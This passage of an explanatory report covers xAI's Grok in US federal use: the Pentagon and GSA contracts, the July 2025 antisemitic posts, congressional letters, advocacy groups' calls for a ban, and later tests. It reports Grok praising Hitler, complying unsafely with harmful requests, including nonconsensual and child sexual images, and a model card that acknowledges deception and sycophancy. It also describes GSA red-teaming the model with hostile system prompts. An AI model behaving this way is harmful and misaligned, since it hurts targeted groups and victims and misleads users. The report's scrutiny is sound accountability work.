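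The Pentagon called the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government". Starshield is a satellite network that SpaceX developed for US government customers, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, writes that SpaceXAI, as xAI was then called, runs Grok and won the 2025 award. But Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had signed its contract with Starshield AI.

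Starshield AI is most likely the name under which SpaceX sells xAI's models to the government. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement whether Starshield AI is a separate legal company, or whether xAI's 2025 promises about prompts and monitoring apply to a product sold under this name.

### What the contract papers contain

Some of the Pentagon's terms became public in September 2026. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government blacked out large parts of the pages.

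The four contracts have much in common, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", help with military decisions or otherwise be useful to the armed forces. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions to help them adapt their models. In return, the companies would brief officials on how the models performed and advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

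The provision most relevant to the July failure covers "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what might go wrong with their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own risks is a conflict of interest. Her objection is stronger in xAI's case because the company's own checks did not stop the July update.

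The Intercept does not report any term that requires xAI to test Grok before changing its system prompt, to tell the Pentagon about such a change, or to disclose a failure like the one in July. Either of the first two would have been an obvious requirement, given xAI's own account of the fault. The redacted passages may contain such terms. Later versions of the contracts also added items for the companies to deliver, but the government withheld the descriptions.

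OpenAI's papers suggest what else such a contract might contain. Its February 2026 amendment for classified networks has a section called "System Oversight", whose text is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for xAI or Google, but the government had not yet released those companies' equivalent papers for classified networks, which weakens the comparison.

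Another OpenAI document called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely refuse a military request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that the document was a draft and that the final contract left the phrase out. The Intercept did not report similar wording in xAI's documents. If the Pentagon did ask xAI for the same thing, it was asking for a more compliant Grok, even though Musk had blamed Grok's compliance for the July posts.

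## Calls to exclude Grok and whether the fixes answered them

Members of Congress objected to Grok for Government within days of its launch, but most asked for answers rather than a ban. Calls for a ban came mainly from a coalition of campaign groups, which argued that federal policy already excluded Grok. A convincing account of the July fault might have satisfied the lawmakers, but the coalition's case depended more on whether Grok met the government's own standards.

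### Lawmakers' questions

On 18 July 2025, ten House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's new Grok contract. According to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, they asked whether Musk could alter the Pentagon's version of Grok on his own, and what would prevent unauthorised changes. They also asked whether the department had audited Grok to make sure it would not produce anything like the July posts in military use. They did not ask Hegseth to cancel the contract and did not mention xAI's apology or fixes, which were about a week old.

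An audit would have been useful because xAI had tested its own repair and published no results. None of xAI's fixes resolved the question about Musk. The company had promised new pre-release checks, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt himself. Because he owns the company, its review process may not be able to block his changes as it could an employee's.

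Three days later, 16 members of both chambers, two of them Republicans, wrote to Musk. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) gave xAI until 11 August to explain how it tests updates. It also asked what checks xAI had introduced since promising in May to stop unreviewed edits to Grok's prompt, and whether anyone had seen signs of antisemitism before the July update went out. Of all the letters, this one dealt most closely with xAI's record of fixing problems. It asked about the 4 July update, whereas xAI blamed one from 7 July, but an answer would still have been valuable because xAI has never explained what Musk's 4 July "improvement" was.

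Jacky Rosen, the Nevada Democrat who led the senators' letter, told a hearing on 10 September that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026).

xAI did reply to a different bipartisan letter, from House members. One of its leaders, the Nebraska Republican Don Bacon, had asked Musk to fix the fault and address why it happened, as the Nebraska Examiner reported. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs wrote back that the posts resulted from an "unintended update" and were "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. That is consistent with the July apology, but "plain and simple" is too strong, since a bug in the prompt doesn't explain why Grok produced Nazi slurs.

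Later in July, two other Democrats, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch of the House Oversight Committee, asked GSA for more information about its use of Grok (FedScoop's *Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*). In September, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth, mostly about how xAI had won its award, but she also asked who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren).

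In March 2026 Warren made ten requests about Grok's use on classified systems. Among other things, she asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its normal test and evaluation process for purchases, and whether it had required xAI to deal with concerns raised by GSA and the National Security Agency (NSA). She did not ask for a ban or discuss xAI's July fixes. JNS reported that a separate group of Senate Democrats also asked Hegseth that year about the Pentagon's plans and safeguards.

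The Pentagon does not appear to have answered any of these letters publicly. When Warren's office announced her March letter, it mentioned her September letter but no reply to it.

### The coalition's case for a ban

On 28 August 2025, a coalition of more than 30 groups asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to prohibit Grok throughout the federal government. OMB sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. Public Citizen (2025), the consumer-advocacy nonprofit that led the coalition, based its case on an executive order and two OMB memoranda:

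- Executive Order 14319, which the groups misnumbered as 14099, is President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 against "woke AI". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully and gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A neutral one does not slant its answers toward a dogma.
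- M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI. It requires an agency to stop using a system if proper risk mitigation is not possible.
- M-25-22, issued the same day, covers buying AI, and requires agencies to make sure that what they buy will be used in line with M-25-21.

The groups listed six kinds of bad output, including the "white genocide" posts, doubts about the Holocaust death toll, climate denial and, last, "MechaHitler". The best part of their argument is the pattern of repeated failures. xAI had repaired Grok after May and made promises, but a worse failure followed in July, so one more repair was not much reassurance. The list is uneven, though, because the item on climate denial also mentions alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act, which have nothing to do with Grok's answers.

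The groups did not discuss xAI's apology or its fix. That weakens their legal case, because M-25-21 requires an agency to drop a system only when it can't mitigate the risk, and xAI said it had removed the cause. The groups needed to argue that the fix had failed or that it left Grok's other faults in place. They could have used their own list to make the second argument.

They also wrote that no language model should be trusted for federal use until Congress passes strong regulation. No fix by xAI could meet that condition. The position is coherent, but it applies equally to ChatGPT and Claude, so it gives officials no reason to exclude only Grok.

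Their complaint about missing evidence was harder to dismiss. They said the two memoranda required a determination or evaluation of Grok, and that nobody had published one.

After GSA signed its OneGov agreement with xAI, the coalition narrowed its request. In Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), dated 29 October, the groups asked OMB to suspend Grok until officials had fully determined whether it complied with the memoranda. They also wanted continued purchases to depend on the publication of any safety tests. They left out their view about language models in general. A working fix could have satisfied this request, since the suspension would end if Grok was found to comply.

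GSA and OMB did not respond to a request for comment on the October letter, and xAI sent an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies" (FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal*). The week before, Edward Forst, then the nominee to run GSA, had told senators that he knew nothing about the decision-making behind the deal but was open to looking into it. The coalition's next letter, in February 2026, mentions no reply from OMB.

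### What Kratsios told the Senate

In October the groups also relied on testimony by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. At the September hearing, Kratsios said the penalties for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking and accurate were "pretty harsh". Three Democratic senators then asked him about Grok.

Rosen wanted a commitment that agencies would not use AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. Kratsios committed only to carrying out the executive order. When she pressed him, he said her examples "obviously" weren't truth-seeking and accurate, and that the order was meant to help avoid such behaviour. Gary Peters of Michigan asked why the administration had not followed its own standards. Kratsios cited the order again and did not say whether buying Grok was consistent with it.

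The October letter misreports the exchange between Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Kratsios. According to the groups, Markey showed Kratsios a post in which Grok described its conservative training, and Kratsios answered that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate. The U.S. Senate record shows that Kratsios gave that answer earlier, in response to a hypothetical question about any AI system trained to adopt a political viewpoint.

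Markey then read out the post, in which Grok wrote that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked whether this should disqualify xAI from federal contracts. Kratsios began with "Yes", but then said the restrictions would apply to models that failed a standard in guidance the administration had not yet issued. The groups had therefore misplaced one answer and left out another that would have helped them more, although a chatbot's description of its own training is weak evidence.

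The groups called the testimony an official acknowledgment that Grok's reported outputs violated the order. That is partly fair, since Kratsios agreed that the antisemitic material Rosen described fell short of the standard. But he did not say that the models on sale to agencies fell short, and none of the three senators asked whether xAI's fix had made a difference. The groups also listed Holocaust denial among the conduct he had condemned, although none of the questions about Grok mentioned it.

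OMB issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. It had little immediate effect on Grok, because xAI's agreement dated from September and agencies have to modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls this a "massive loophole" and objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate their own models. Hickok's organisation signed the coalition's letters, so this is a critic's reading, but "to the extent practicable" does seem to let agencies keep Grok without retesting it.

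### xAI's defence and the government's tests

xAI could say in its defence that it had quickly found and removed a fault confined to the @grok bot, which no agency was buying, and had retested the bot on the threads that set it off. The coalition's two later letters describe no second outburst like the one on 8 July, which is some evidence that the repair worked.

GSA also ran its own tests of Grok. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described the method in August 2025 in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. His staff planned to test each model with no system prompt, an ordinary one, and a "negative" one meant to attack it. This is a good way to check xAI's explanation, which would look stronger if Grok produced Nazi material only under hostile instructions. If Grok did so without a system prompt, the underlying model would be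 at fault.

In September an unnamed GSA official told FedScoop that the team had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July problems and looked for their cause. GSA then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines (FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). This is the best outside support xAI has, but the official did not say whether the team had reproduced the posts or what it thought had caused them. As the official described it, the clearance covered Grok 4 but not Grok 4 Fast, which agencies could buy under the same deal. GSA may have treated the two models as one family.

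No agency appears to have published an evaluation of Grok, so outsiders can't check GSA's conclusion.

Some GSA staff took a harsher view by early 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a report on Grok's safety problems that a team studying AI at the agency had sent to senior officials. The team wrote that the failures were not limited to unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

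"Unguarded" presumably means without protective instructions or filters. If so, the finding suggests that the July instructions brought out a weakness Grok already had. xAI could answer that customers normally get Grok with its protections in place. According to Hickok, GSA has said that USAi adds no guardrails beyond those the model providers supply, so GSA would have to rely on those protections if it put Grok on the platform.

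Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, told the newspaper that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the GSA schedule. Yet Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of safety concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. Officials had put xAI's logo on the site without offering any of its models.

At the Pentagon, the responsible-AI team under Matthew Johnson had sent memos to superiors questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, the Journal's sources said. A Pentagon spokesman responded that the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. The Journal also described a classified NSA review that found particular security concerns with Grok. Warren cited that review in March, but it dates from November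 2024, so it can't show whether the July 2025 fix worked.

### Later tests and the image scandal

The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared Grok with five other models after the repair. ADL (2026) used more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, and people and AI systems assessed the answers. The chats took place from August to October 2025, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. Grok came last with 21 out of 100, and Claude came first with 80, Tom's Guide reports.

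The index measured how well models recognise and counter harmful claims, not whether they volunteer them, so Grok could lose points for failing to challenge a user even if it never praised Hitler. The test covered anti-Jewish tropes, anti-Zionist content and extremist narratives, and Jewish Insider (2026) notes that the models generally did better on familiar tropes than on the other two categories. People disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, but a gap of 59 points is hard to attribute to that disagreement alone.

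xAI never claimed that deleting eleven lines would make Grok good at countering antisemitism, so the low score doesn't refute its explanation. It does suggest that the problem was wider than one faulty update to one bot.

In December 2025, users began using Grok to make sexualised images of women without their consent, and of children. In March, Warren cited researchers' estimates of more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. In Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), the coalition gave these images as its main new reason for excluding Grok. It argued that M-25-21 requires agencies to drop a system when they can't adequately reduce a foreseeable risk of severe harm. It asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies had approved it, and explain the legal basis for keeping it.

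The images were not directly connected to the instructions xAI deleted in July, and that fix could not have prevented them. But they support the coalition's argument about a pattern, because Grok had again gone along with harmful requests. In January, Musk announced that xAI would limit its image tools to paying customers. As with the July fix, the groups did not discuss this restriction, although they could easily have objected that a subscription fee does not stop abuse.

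European authorities opened formal investigations, while US agencies showed little sign of reassessing Grok, according to Lawfare. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that agencies must consider a material change in risk, and that continuing to rely on Grok raised the question of whether they could defend that choice legally. When Representative Zoe Lofgren confronted Kratsios about the images, he suggested that federal employees who used Grok inappropriately should lose their jobs, MeriTalk reported. He also said that children needed guardrails. Dismissing staff would deter misuse inside government but would not address the coalition's complaint, which was about the product.

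Fortune (2025) reported in July that critics had also faulted xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. In such reports, developers tell customers what they tested for, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what they found. In August, Public Citizen quoted experts who called the omission "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". The criticism came from people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

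xAI has since published reports on its models, known as model cards, which partly meets the complaint. Hickok finds them thin. The card for Grok 4 acknowledged deception, political bias and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI was doing to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Under M-26-04, cards like these are part of the minimum evidence that vendors must give agencies, and OMB has not specified how detailed they need to be.
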